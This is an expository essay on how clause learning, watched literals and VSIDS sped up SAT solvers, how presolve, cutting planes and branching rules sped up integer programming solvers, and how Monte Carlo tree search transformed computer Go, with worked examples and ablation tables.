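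A conflict occurs when every literal in a clause is false. DPLL then backs up one decision at a time, but it doesn't record why the conflict happened, so it can run into the same conflict many times.

### One conflict, step by step

Suppose a large formula includes these five clauses, where ∨ means "or":

(¬x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ x3), (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4), (¬x4 ∨ x5), (¬x4 ∨ ¬x5)

The solver has already decided to make x9 true, which has no bearing on these clauses. It now decides to make x1 true. The first two clauses force x2 and x3 to be true, the third then forces x4, and the fourth forces x5. This makes both literals of the fifth clause false, which is a conflict. An implication graph shows what forced what:

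```
x1 ---> x2 ---+
 |            +---> x4 ---> x5 ---> conflict
 +----> x3 ---+      |                 ^
                     +-----------------+

x9   (no arrows)
```

DPLL would now make x1 false, keep x9 unchanged and continue. If it later changed x9, it could make x1 true again and repeat the same steps to the same conflict. With 20 unrelated decisions instead of one, it could reach that conflict once for every combination of their values, about a million times.

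A clause-learning solver instead traces the arrows back from the conflict. It looks for a unique implication point, an assignment that lies on every path from the latest decision to the conflict. The decision itself, x1, always qualifies. In this example, x4 also qualifies, but x2 does not, because one path bypasses it through x3. Modern solvers normally use the point nearest the conflict, called the first unique implication point, which here is x4. The solver combines the violated clause (¬x4 ∨ ¬x5) with the clause that forced x5, (¬x4 ∨ x5). This cancels x5 and leaves ¬x4, which the solver adds to the formula as a new clause.

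Since the new clause has only one literal, x4 must be false whatever x9 is. The solver jumps back past x1 and x9 to the root of the tree and fixes x4 as false for the rest of the search. If the fifth clause had been (¬x4 ∨ ¬x5 ∨ ¬x9), the solver would have learned (¬x4 ∨ ¬x9). It would then have kept x9 and jumped back only to that decision, where the new clause would have forced x4 to be false.

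The solver could also have traced the conflict back to x1 and learned ¬x1, which is correct but weaker than ¬x4. If x4 is false, x2 and x3 can't both be true, so x1 must be false. But learning only ¬x1 would not stop the solver from making x4 true through other assignments.

### GRASP and relsat

*GRASP* (1996), by Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, presented the solver that brought clause learning into SAT. The solver's basic version traced conflicts back to the decision variable, producing clauses like ¬x1 above, and a refinement used unique implication points. Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman had already used the idea of jumping back to the cause of a failure in a 1977 program for analysing circuits, and researchers on other constraint problems had developed it further. GRASP traced the causes through unit propagation and stored them as ordinary clauses, so that later propagation could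 use them.

Many of the test problems came from the search for faults in circuits. GRASP solved one group of 149 in a total of 126 seconds. TEGUS and POSIT, two leading solvers that went back one decision at a time, each left more than half of the group unsolved with a limit of 10,000 seconds per problem. These formulas were very sparse, which suited GRASP's conflict analysis. On the problem ii16b1, however, GRASP ran out of time, while TEGUS and POSIT each needed about 20 seconds. Marques-Silva and Sakallah suggested that some applications might call for running a simpler solver first and using GRASP only if it failed.

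*Using CSP Look-Back Techniques to Solve Real-World SAT Instances* (Bayardo and Schrag, 1997) added backjumping (going back several decisions at once) and clause learning to a DPLL solver. The resulting solver, relsat, limits stored clauses by relevance, keeping a learned clause only while at most a fixed number of its variables, such as four, have changed assignment since it was learned.

Bayardo and Schrag could switch each technique on or off in the same program. They ran each version 100 times per problem with a ten-minute limit and averaged the times of the successful runs.

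| Version | bf1355-075 (circuit fault) | ssa2670-141 (circuit fault) | hanoi4 (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | all runs failed | all runs failed | all runs failed |
| Backjumping only | 115 s, none failed | 415 s, 23% failed | 325 s, 94% failed |
| Backjumping and learning | 0.6 s, none failed | 46 s, none failed | 183 s, 1% failed |

On the first problem, learning made the solver about 190 times faster than backjumping alone. POSIT took 9.8 hours, nearly 60,000 times as long as the solver with learning, but another solver with backjumping took 17 seconds. On ssa2670-141, POSIT took 50 seconds, about as long as relsat. The experiment shows that learning can help enormously on some problems, but it does not establish a typical speedup.

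### Chaff

The 2001 solver Chaff made clause learning much faster in practice. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues reported in *Chaff* that solvers usually spent more than 90 percent of their time on unit propagation, and that the main bottleneck was memory access. Solvers often had to wait for data that were missing from the processor's cache.

The obvious way to do unit propagation is to keep a counter of false literals for each clause. When a literal becomes false, the solver has to update the counter of every clause that contains it, then reverse these updates when it backtracks. For a clause with 100 literals, nearly all of this work is wasted, since the clause can't force the value of its last literal until the other 99 are false.

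Chaff watches only two literals in each clause. While neither is false, the clause can't force an assignment, so the solver can skip it. When one becomes false, the solver looks for another literal that isn't false to watch instead. If there is none, the other watched literal must be true. Backtracking only removes assignments, so the solver can keep watching the same literals afterward.

Watching two literals per clause is partly a response to hardware. It lets a solver skip clauses, which saves work on any machine but saves more time when the processor would otherwise have to wait for memory. It also reduces the work of handling learned clauses, which can be long and very numerous. An earlier solver, SATO, had also tracked two literals per clause, but it had to restore their positions when it backtracked.

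Chaff's other main contribution was a rule for choosing decisions called VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum). Each literal has a score, which rises by one whenever the solver adds a clause containing it. The solver picks the unassigned literal with the highest score and periodically divides all the scores by a constant. If the constant is 2, a literal with a score of 8 falls to 1 after three divisions, below a literal that has since appeared in two new clauses. The solver therefore favors literals involved in recent conflicts. VSIDS also takes little computation because the scores change only when there is a conflict. DLIS, a popular older rule, counts how often each literal appears in clauses that are not yet satisfied, so its counts change with every assignment.

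Moskewicz and colleagues claimed that Chaff was at least ten times faster than other publicly available solvers on difficult circuit-design problems, and in several cases a hundred times faster. On the older DIMACS collection, it was often no better. SATO solved one group there in 1.3 seconds where Chaff took 6.2, though Chaff was six times faster on a harder group. The large gains came on problems from the verification of microprocessors:

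| Test set | Problems | GRASP | SATO | Chaff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS 1.0 | 48 | 5 unfinished | 5 unfinished | all in 48 s |
| SSS 1.0a | 8 | 6 unfinished | 6 unfinished | all in 20 s |
| SSS-SAT 1.0 | 100 | not competitive | 32 of 41 tried unfinished | all in 457 s |
| FVP-UNSAT 1.0 | 4 | 2 of 3 tried unfinished | 2 of 3 tried unfinished | all in 735 s |
| VLIW-SAT 1.0 | 100 | 19 of 20 tried unfinished | 19 of 20 tried unfinished | all in 3,143 s |

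Many of these runs hit the time limit, which was 1,000 seconds per problem in most and 100 in some, so the true speedups are unknown but probably larger than the recorded times suggest. However, Moskewicz and colleagues could not run GRASP with its best published settings because the configuration files were unavailable. Later tests by Biere and colleagues on identical processors confirm a large gain over GRASP on broader sets of problems.

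### Ranking the components

In *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011) tested these techniques by switching off or replacing one component of MiniSat at a time. They used 1,000 problems from 12 fields, each in ten random orderings, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run.

| Version of MiniSat | Runs solved, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 9,068 |
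| No restarts | 8,653 |
| Counters instead of two watched literals | 8,409 |
| DLIS instead of VSIDS | 6,932 |
| No clause learning | 4,837 |

A restart drops the current decisions but keeps the learned clauses. Clause learning is clearly the most important of the four components, followed by VSIDS. However, how important VSIDS appears depends on what it is compared with. MiniSat solved more runs when it chose its decisions completely at random (7,325) than when it used DLIS.

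The measured benefit of clause learning is probably somewhat exaggerated. Switching off learning also removed backjumping, and the program still spent time analysing conflicts because VSIDS needs the results. Katebi and colleagues also gave more weight to fields where SAT solvers had been successful, which favours techniques those solvers already used. Two of the three researchers had invented GRASP. But the relsat experiment, which tested learning separately from backjumping, also suggests that learning helps.

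The value of learning also varied a lot between fields. Without it, MiniSat still solved 965 of 1,000 runs on circuit testing, one of GRASP's intended applications. On software verification, it solved 336 of 1,200 runs without learning and 1,006 with it. On network configuration, it solved none of the 100 runs without learning and 87 with it.

### What the discoveries cost

Two people presented GRASP, two presented relsat and five presented Chaff. Relsat had fewer than 2,000 lines of code, including comments and blank lines. Two of Chaff's developers, Matthew Moskewicz and Conor Madigan, began the work as undergraduates at Princeton. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Recent grads develop revolutionary software* (2001), Moskewicz did it as independent study and Madigan in his free time. They started by reading papers on SAT and were surprised that they could write a solver as fast as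 the existing ones.

The computers were modest too. The running times published for GRASP and its two rivals add up to roughly 40 days on a single workstation with 64 MB of memory, and GRASP accounts for about two and a half of those days. Moskewicz and colleagues used a server with four 336 MHz processors. They stopped testing SATO on one set of problems for "lack of hope and limited compute cycles", although the remaining 59 would have taken at most 16 hours on one processor.

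These figures leave out unpublished test runs and failed ideas, so the true development compute was higher, but it was probably not very large. If Chaff's developers did everything on that server, a full year of continuous use would be four processor-years. Ranking the components later took more computing than the published GRASP tests. In the study by Katebi and colleagues, the runs that hit the time limit alone used about 290 processor-days, on much faster processors.

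Clause learning is therefore a good example of an insight that needed little computing. Chaff also needed little, but its developers relied more on experiments. They measured where solvers spent their time, and they implemented and tested the existing decision rules before designing VSIDS. They credited the speedup to efficient engineering rather than to sophisticated learning.

Suitable test problems may have mattered more than computing power. GRASP's developers drew on circuit testing and Chaff's on microprocessor verification, fields where engineers already had large formulas to solve. Bayardo and Schrag found that learning helped little on random formulas, a common benchmark at the time. They thought practical problems often contain parts that a solver can rule out with short, easily derived clauses. A researcher who tested clause learning only on random formulas might reasonably have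 dropped it.

A discovery that required little computing power can still depend on hardware for much of its value. In the time leap challenge, the newer machine helped Knuth's clause-learning solver but not his plain backtracking solver. The oldest computer in that experiment was from 1999, so the results can't show whether clause learning would already have been worthwhile on 1977 machines.

### Many small changes after Chaff

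A natural reply is that GRASP and Chaff were only the beginning, and that later progress came from many small changes that developers had to test. The later solvers support this to a large extent. Biere and colleagues describe what the important ones added:

| Solver | Main additions |
|---|---|
| MiniSat (2003) | Shorter learned clauses and faster bookkeeping for VSIDS |
| SatELite with MiniSat (2005) | Simplifying the formula before the search |
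| Rsat (2007) | Very frequent restarts, and reusing a variable's previous value |
| PrecoSAT (2009) | Inprocessing, which means simplifying the formula during the search |
| Glucose (2011 winner) | A quality measure for deciding which learned clauses to keep |
| MapleSAT (2016) | Separate search modes for formulas with and without solutions |
| Kissat (2020) | Better use of local search, and more aggressive scheduling of inprocessing |
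| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | Adding new variables that make the formula more compact |

Glucose rates a clause by counting the different decision levels among its literals. All assignments that follow from one decision share a level. A clause whose literals come from levels 3, 3 and 7 has a value of 2. Clauses with low values tend to be more useful, so Glucose deletes those with high values first.

Some of these additions are distinct ideas, but their individual effects are often small. In the ablation by Katebi and colleagues, the complete MiniSat program solved 9,068 runs, compared with 8,997 without shortening its learned clauses and 8,918 without reusing previous values. They concluded that developers have to find the best settings for such refinements by trial and error. The 2010 version of MiniSat could also solve most of their test problems, which left little room for any refinement to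 show a benefit.

On the 2022 competition problems, Chaff solved 40 more than GRASP, and the 2022 winner solved 234 more than Chaff. Together, the later changes made a large difference, but the 234 can't be credited to the newer techniques alone, because all of these later solvers also use clause learning.

Progress was uneven from year to year. In the fuller results of Biere and colleagues, the MapleSAT versions that won in 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 problems from the 2022 set. On the 2020 set, they solved 179, 181 and 191 respectively. The 2019 winner solved 245 problems from the 2022 set, and the 2020 version of Kissat solved 276.

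It can be hard to tell which change caused an improvement. SatELite with MiniSat won the 2005 competition by a wide margin, and Biere and colleagues associate the jump in performance around that time with preprocessing. But when they tested the combination against the 2005 version of MiniSat on six older and newer problem sets, it was only slightly better on three, clearly better on one and worse on two. CryptoMiniSat, which won in 2010, was best known for its special handling of parity constraints, but the competition version never used this feature because it could not recognise parity constraints with more than two inputs.

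Telling a small improvement from luck requires many runs, so the later work needs more computing time. The 2022 winner used about 68 processor-hours on the 2022 problems it solved and another 165 on the 119 it failed to solve within the time limit. One pass over one year's problems therefore takes nearly ten processor-days, about four times what GRASP used in all its published tests. With one core per problem, a cluster like the one Biere and colleagues used can finish the pass in under an hour and a half. Developers who try dozens of versions on several years' problems need access to such a cluster, while GRASP's developers could manage with a workstation.

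The competitions, held in their current form since 2002, helped spread improvements between groups. Different groups built the MapleSAT winners of 2017, 2018 and 2019 by adding to earlier versions, and MapleSAT itself was based on Glucose. The organisers also regularly supply new problems, which in recent years have made up at least three-quarters of the total. No research group could contribute more than 14 of the 400.

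Progress in the competitions does not always carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva that tested the winners from 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT, a related task where the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. A MaxSAT program calls a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly different formulas. The newer solvers were no better than MiniSat except on two families of problems. A later study found that CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin on a different task that also involves repeated calls.

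## Which components made integer programming solvers faster

The main components of an integer programming solver are presolve, cutting planes, branching rules, primal heuristics, conflict analysis and symmetry handling. None of them dominates the way clause learning does in SAT. Most of them speed up the solver by shrinking its search tree.

### Presolve and cutting planes

Presolve simplifies a model before the search starts. For example, if x, y and z all lie between 0 and 1, the constraint x + y + z ≤ 5 always holds, so the solver deletes it. *Solving Mixed Integer Programs in Practice* (2017), a set of slides from the solver company Gurobi, gives an extreme case. Presolve reduces the model neos-787933 from 1,897 constraints and 236,376 variables to 41 constraints and 126 variables. It also tightens the LP relaxation's bound from 3 to 30.

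A cutting plane removes fractional solutions of the relaxation but no whole-number ones. Suppose a solver has to maximise x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 3, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The relaxation reaches 1.5, for example at x = 1 and y = 0.5. Dividing the constraint by 2 gives x + y ≤ 1.5. Since x + y has to be a whole number, it can't exceed 1, so the solver adds the cut x + y ≤ 1. Every corner of the remaining region is a whole-number point, and solving the relaxation again gives a whole-number solution with value 1 without any branching.

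Plain branch and bound needs five nodes for this problem. Setting y to 0 gives a whole-number solution with a value of 1, but setting y to 1 leaves x at 0.5 and the bound at 1.5, so the solver also has to branch on x.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) gives a small example that branch and bound can't solve at all, with the constraint 2x + 2y ≤ 1. If x and y can be any whole numbers, positive or negative, a lower y can always offset a higher x in the relaxation, so some branch always keeps the bound at 0.5. Presolve halves the constraint and rounds it to x + y ≤ 0, which ends the search at once. According to *Presolve and Cutting Planes* (2009), a set of lecture slides, presolve turns the original model into a new one, while cutting planes are added to an existing model to exclude a solution of its relaxation.

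Rounding also works when some variables can be fractions, with a correction. If x is a whole number, y is any number from 0 up, and x − y ≤ b, then

x − y/(1 − f) ≤ ⌊b⌋,

where ⌊b⌋ is b rounded down and f is the part lost in rounding. From x − y ≤ 2.5 this produces the cut x − 2y ≤ 2, which excludes the point x = 2.5, y = 0. The technique's name is mixed-integer rounding, or MIR. Gomory mixed-integer cuts, named after the mathematician Ralph Gomory, apply the same formula to a combination of constraints that the solver reads off its solution to the relaxation. In theory, they always exclude the current fractional solution.

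Other cuts use the structure of particular constraints. In the budget example, the depot and the crane together cost 13 million, more than the 10 million available, so d + c ≤ 1. The depot and the siding together also exceed the budget, so d + s ≤ 1. With these two cover cuts, the best solution of the relaxation is to build the crane and the siding for a return of 18, so the search needs one node instead of three.

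### Branching, heuristics, conflicts and symmetry

When a solver branches, its choice of variable affects the size of the whole search tree. Strong branching tests each candidate variable by solving a linear program for each of its two branches. This keeps trees small but takes a lot of computation at every node.

Pseudo-costs take less computation because they reuse past results. Suppose a solver is minimising an objective, and its value was 13 when the solver branched on x = 2.7. Rounding x down to 2 raised the objective to 20, or 10 per unit of change in x, and rounding up to 3 raised it to 19, or 20 per unit. If x is later 5.4 and the objective is 17, the solver estimates 17 + 0.4 × 10 = 21 for rounding down and 17 + 0.6 × 20 = 29 for rounding up, without solving either linear program.

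Pseudo-costs date from the 1970s and strong branching from the 1990s. Reliability branching, introduced in 2005, combines the two by using strong branching on a variable until there is enough history to rely on its pseudo-costs. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch call it a major step forward, because the earliest branching decisions matter most and there is no history for calculating pseudo-costs at that stage.

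Primal heuristics look for good whole-number solutions, for example by rounding the relaxation's solution or solving a smaller version of the problem. A good early solution lets the solver discard more branches. Conflict analysis comes from SAT and works much like clause learning. Symmetry handling keeps the solver from examining equivalent versions of the same plan. With ten identical trucks and ten different routes, swapping the trucks gives about 3.6 million equivalent versions of every plan.

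### Switching components off

In a much-cited 2004 ablation, Bixby, Fenelon, Gu, Rothberg and Wunderling ran the 2002 version of CPLEX on 106 instances with and without each component, keeping everything else the same. *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts* (Cornuéjols, 2012) reports the average slowdowns.

| Component switched off | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Cutting planes | 54 |
| Presolve | 11 |
| Selection of branching variables | 3 |
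| Primal heuristics | 1.5 |

In a similar experiment, they switched off CPLEX's eight families of cuts one at a time.

| Family switched off | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Gomory mixed-integer | 2.5 |
| Mixed-integer rounding | 1.8 |
| Knapsack cover | 1.4 |
| Flow cover or implied bounds | 1.2 each |
| Path | 1.04 |
| Clique or GUB cover | 1.02 each |

Gomory cuts mattered most, and the second most important component is another form of them. The factors of 1.04 and 1.02 could easily be noise, since Koch, Martin and Pfetsch say that measuring small changes requires several hundred instances or more.

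Bixby and Rothberg (2007), in *Progress in computational mixed integer programming*, found the same ranking. Switching off presolve made the solver about ten times slower, and only cutting planes had a larger effect. Among the cuts, removing Gomory cuts hurt performance the most, as Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*. Bixby and Rothberg had both worked on the 2004 study, so their findings do not independently confirm its results.

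Achterberg and Wunderling tested the components again in 2013, using CPLEX 12.5, and Gurobi's slides chart some of their results. Ten families of cuts contributed between 2 and 48 percent each, so even the best contributed less than Gomory cuts had in 2002. Branching rules made a much larger difference. Choosing a variable at random was 2 percent better than the common-sense rule of branching on the variable whose value is furthest from a whole number. Pseudo-costs that start from strong branching were 548 percent better than that rule, and reliability branching was 736 percent better, a factor of about 8.4.

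Presolve consists mostly of small improvements. In tests of 22 kinds of reduction in Gurobi 5.6, the most valuable was worth 30 percent. Four others were worth between 15 and 22 percent, and none of the remaining 17 exceeded 7 percent.

The factor of 1.5 for heuristics understates their practical value, because it measures the time to a proven optimum and many users only want a good solution quickly. In Timo Berthold's tests of the solver SCIP, heuristics cut the time to a first solution from 35 seconds to 9, but the time to a proven optimum only from 90 seconds to 79.

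### Why the factors do not multiply

The four component factors from 2004 multiply to about 2,700, but CPLEX would not necessarily be 2,700 times slower without all four. Suppose an instance takes 100 seconds with components A and B both off, and 10 seconds with both on. The total gain is tenfold, but multiplying the slowdowns from turning off each component alone can give a very different number.

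| | Only A on | Only B on | Product of ablation factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B do the same job | 10 s | 10 s | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| A and B need each other | 100 s | 100 s | 10 × 10 = 100 |

The cuts in CPLEX evidently overlap, because the factors for the eight families multiply to about 9.8, far below the 54 for switching off all cuts at once. When one family is switched off, the others make up for part of the loss. Components also make each other more effective. Koch and colleagues give the example of a presolve step that removes some variables and so allows another step to remove more. An ablation therefore measures what a component contributes when all the others are present, which may differ a lot from what it added when it was new.

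Multiplying the gains between versions is also risky. Bixby (2012) explains in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that he got a factor of over 29,000 for CPLEX 1.2 to 11 by multiplying eleven factors, one per release. Each factor covered the models that at least one of two successive versions could solve, so the set of models changed from step to step. This is probably one reason the result is so much larger than Lodi's 67.9.

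### Three decades without Gomory's cuts

Gomory devised his first cuts over a few days in 1957, while working for the US Navy. He first solved small problems by hand, then programmed the method on a computer with about 100 characters of memory, which he could use only late at night. With it he solved problems with four or five variables. In 1960 he extended the idea to mixed-integer problems, but three years later he described these newer cuts as "almost completely computationally untested".

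Researchers came to regard Gomory's cuts as impractical, usually complaining that a solver would need far too many of them. Around 1990, Padberg and Rinaldi, who had great success with specialised cuts for the travelling salesman problem, ruled out combining Gomory's cuts with tree search on large problems. Cornuéjols found little published evidence for such views.

In 1993 he persuaded Sebastian Ceria, a PhD student, to try the cuts. Branch and bound solved 86 percent of the test instances from MIPLIB with Gomory cuts and 55 percent without them. On the instances that both versions solved, the cuts also made the program faster on average, and at least ten times faster in a couple of cases. One referee saw nothing new in the paper, and another distrusted the results so much that he asked for the code. The associate editor recommended rejection, but the editor overruled the recommendation,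 and the paper by Balas, Ceria, Cornuéjols and Natraj appeared in 1996.

Cornuéjols gives three reasons for the success. His group added all the available cuts at once, whereas Gomory had added them one at a time. They combined the cuts with branching instead of relying on cuts alone. Linear programming codes had also become more stable.

Gomory's cuts were part of some thirty years of relevant research, almost none of which, according to Bixby, had reached commercial solvers. In 1998, the developers of CPLEX 6.5 set out to include as many of these ideas as possible. The new version was more than ten times faster than the previous one on the same machine, the largest speedup in Bixby's record. The second largest, a factor of nearly 5.5, came earlier in the 1990s, when the dual simplex algorithm for linear programs matured. Carlton Lemke had proposed that algorithm in 1954.

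These two releases account for about 5.8 of the 14.8 doublings in Bixby's product of speedups. The other nine releases averaged about one doubling each, so together their steady improvements contributed more than the two jumps. The 1998 jump combined many ideas. Progress also continued after the backlog, and Bixby reports that Gurobi became 16 times faster between 2009 and 2012.

### What held the ideas back

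Slow hardware can explain the early part of the delay. Gomory's first computer could barely hold the method, and an important solver of the 1960s stored its data on tape, which forced it to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another.

Hardware does not explain well how integer programming solvers developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Crowder, Johnson and Padberg in 1983, and Van Roy and Wolsey in 1987, added cutting planes and presolve to commercial solvers and solved practical problems that had seemed intractable, using the machines of the time. Commercial solvers still kept their integer programming methods from the 1970s.

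Linear programming codes were a more lasting obstacle, because a solver has to solve a new linear program after each round of cuts. Bixby also notes that the most powerful codes were closed systems that researchers could not easily call from their own programs. XMP, from 1979, and later CPLEX made this much easier.

Rounding errors can make a cut slightly wrong, and it may then remove the best solution. Developers therefore don't use the textbook formula directly. The safeguards in *Presolve and Cutting Planes* include limiting the number of Gomory cuts, rejecting those whose coefficients differ too much in size, and adding them only at the root. Cornuéjols says solvers still occasionally remove the best solution even with such precautions.

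Neglect seems to be the main reason for the last ten or fifteen years of the delay. Cuts had already worked in two modified commercial solvers, and one doctoral student's experiments were enough to overturn the accepted view of Gomory cuts. Bixby thinks the success of the 1970s solvers led the field to stagnate.

If hardware was the obstacle, the idea took little computing to find but was of little use until machines improved, as the compute-dependent view predicts. If the obstacle was inadequate linear programming codes or too little numerical care, the gain had to wait for other software work, including much trial and error, but not necessarily for large computers. If the obstacle was neglect, developers could have made much of the gain years earlier on machines they already had. That would favour the software-led view more clearly and count against Hanson's suggestion that people try new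 algorithms as soon as computers allow. But thinking alone was not enough, since researchers had the theory for decades and dismissed part of it without running the experiments.

### The shrinking reach of new ideas

Koch and colleagues observe that new ideas affect ever smaller subsets of instances. Readers can check this for one version in IBM's release report, *CPLEX Optimization Studio 12.10 Performance improvements* (2020).

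| Change | Gain | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Better restarts | 12% | 7% |
| Better zero-half cuts for some models | 10% | 5% |
| Better handling of indicator variables | 20% | 0.01% |
| Heuristics | 1–2% | overall figure |
| Cuts derived from infeasible branches | 2% | overall figure |

A 12 percent gain on 7 percent of models raises the overall average by only about 0.8 percent. Together, the changes in the table produce a gain of roughly 5 percent, which matches the gain IBM reports on models taking over a second. For small changes like these, the factors do seem to multiply. The gain was larger on harder models, at 8 percent on those taking over 10 seconds and 10 percent on those taking over 100 seconds. The 0.01 percent figure is odd because it amounts to half a model in IBM's test set of 5,118.

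This supports the remark about narrow reach, but one release isn't enough evidence that the reach is shrinking. A narrow change can still be very valuable to the people it helps. For example, the same version of CPLEX ran 66 times faster on one family of location problems when it used a method for splitting up large models.

Improvements that affect few models are harder to detect, so developing them takes more compute. A change that affects 7 percent of models would affect only about seven of the 106 instances in the 2004 ablation, but about 360 in IBM's set. In IBM's comparison of the old and new versions, just the 94 runs that hit the time limit took about 11 days on a machine running 12 threads.

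Writing a competitive solver also takes more programming than it used to. When Alexander Martin finished SIP in 1998, it was about as good as CPLEX. By 2012 its successor SCIP and the accompanying tools had grown to about 800,000 lines of code, and Koch, Martin and Pfetsch thought that nobody could write a state-of-the-art solver as a PhD thesis any more.

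## Computer Go before and after Monte Carlo tree search

Computer Go offers a clearer test than integer programming of whether slow machines or neglect delayed the best ideas. In 1993, the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that chose its moves by playing random games, but programs of this kind only started winning tournaments in 2006. In between, computers became much faster and researchers found a better way to combine random games with a search tree.

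### Why alpha-beta search failed

With 250 legal moves per position in Go, even the smallest possible alpha-beta tree eight plies deep has about 7.8 billion final positions, compared with about 3 million in chess. But Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, points out that chess techniques still could not beat experienced Go players on a 9×9 board. Go on that board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per position, so the number of moves was not the main obstacle.

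Go programs lacked a good evaluation function. According to the overview article *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the best hand-written functions judged positions at a beginner's level. Positions are hard to judge because a player with less territory often has a better strategic position, and a stone can affect a fight hundreds of moves later. Chess programs can stop searching at quiet positions, where no capture is available, and count the material, but Coulom notes that most Go positions are unsettled even when nobody can capture anything.

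### Programs built from Go knowledge

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upward. To make a game even, the weaker player starts with one extra stone on the board for each rank of difference.

The programs of the 1980s and 1990s imitated human reasoning. They matched patterns, searched local fights and estimated each side's influence over empty areas. They also split the board into separate problems. *Monte-Carlo Go Developments* (Bouzy and Helmstetter, 2003) says this gave them a biased view of the whole game. They were very difficult to improve.

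Many Faces of Go, by David Fotland, was one of the best early Go programs. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) reports that the program's latest version had earned a rank of 12 kyu against people on an internet Go server. Just before Monte Carlo programs took over, the strongest knowledge-based programs were ranked 6 kyu on KGS, another online server. If the two servers' scales agree, that is an improvement of six ranks in about 13 years.

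Other records suggest faster progress. In the Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000, the year's best program received a large handicap against strong teenagers. Grace finds that programs improved there by a little under one stone a year, though the gains came in jumps. She also cites Fotland's warning that early ratings are unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

### Random games instead of an evaluation

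Brügmann's program, Gobble, played each position out to the end with mostly random moves, counted the score, and repeated this many times. It then chose the move with the best average result. Gobble needed no evaluation function because the score of a finished game can be counted exactly. Apart from the rules, the only Go knowledge Brügmann gave it was not to fill its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive.

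Gobble reached about 25 kyu on a 9×9 board, a little better than a human beginner. Brügmann developed it on a PC with a 286 processor, and he writes on his page about the program that he did computer Go "on the side" of his work on quantum gravity.

The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games. If scores vary by 100 points, an average accurate to one point requires about 10,000 games. Brügmann's PC played several hundred games in about a minute. To get more information from each game, Gobble credited a move with the result of every game in which the player made it at any stage. Researchers later called this "all moves as first".

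Brügmann saw that it would be better to record how well each move did after a particular earlier move, and then after longer sequences. Extending the sequences far enough would produce a complete tree search, but each extra level requires more games, so he postponed it. This is close to Hanson's account of progress, in which people have plenty of ideas that their computers are too slow to explore.

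Ten years later, Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter's programs, Olga and Oleg, could play 7,000 to 10,000 random games a second on 2 GHz computers. That is roughly 1,000 times Gobble's speed on the 286, though some of the gain came from more efficient code. Both programs still lost to GNU Go, a free knowledge-based program, by more than 30 points a game on the 9×9 board. On the full board, Oleg lost seven games by an average of 83 points.

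Bouzy and Helmstetter also measured how Oleg's strength depended on the number of random games:

| Random games per move | Average result against the 10,000-game version |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −12.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | +3.2 points |

The first tenfold increase in the number of random games added about 13 points and the second about 3, with an uncertainty of ±3 points. More games make the average more accurate, but it is still an average against an opponent who plays badly. A move that fails against one good reply can look excellent if random opponents usually miss that reply.

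The obvious remedy was to search two moves deep and assume the opponent would choose the best reply. Both programs then did slightly worse, although the difference was within the margin of error. The highest of several noisy averages tends to overestimate its move's true value by chance. For example, if eleven moves all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have a standard error of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.6. By 2003, neither faster machines nor a simple two-move search had made programs based on random games competitive.

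### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Coulom solved this problem in 2006 with his program Crazy Stone, which won the 9×9 tournament at that year's Computer Olympiad. Instead of searching to a fixed depth, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) adds positions to the tree gradually. Each random game, or playout, has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, preferring those that have done well.
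2. **Expansion.** When it leaves the tree, it adds the first new position it reaches.
3. **Simulation.** It plays the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the record of every position in the tree that the game passed through.

The selection step has to balance moves that look good against moves with few playouts. Also in 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a rule from research on gambling machines, where a player must learn which machine pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Coulom's slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, give this upper confidence bound, or UCB, as

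UCBᵢ = Wᵢ/Nᵢ + c × √(log t / Nᵢ),

where Wᵢ is the number of wins for move i, Nᵢ is its number of playouts, t is the number of playouts for all moves, and c controls how much the program explores. The program picks the move with the highest value.

Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 playouts and move B has won 5 of 10. Then t is 110 and its natural logarithm is 4.70. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + √(4.70/100) = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + √(4.70/10) = 1.19. The program tries B, because ten playouts give little evidence of how good it is. If B then loses eight times in a row, its score falls to 0.79 and the program returns to A. With c = 0.2, the program would have chosen A from the start, by 0.643 to 0.637.

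Kocsis and Szepesvári applied this rule at every position in the tree and called the method UCT. As playouts accumulate, more of them go to the best replies, so the average approaches the minimax value. With a large enough c and unlimited time, UCT finds the best move.

Crazy Stone used a different selection rule, but it too moved gradually from averaging to minimax. Coulom compared averaging, taking the maximum, and Crazy Stone's mixture of the two against estimates based on twice as many playouts. After 128 playouts, taking the maximum overestimated a position by 37 points on average, averaging underestimated it by about 3, and the mixture was off by 1.4. After 262,144 playouts, averaging and taking the maximum were both off by less than a point, and the mixture was off by almost nothing.

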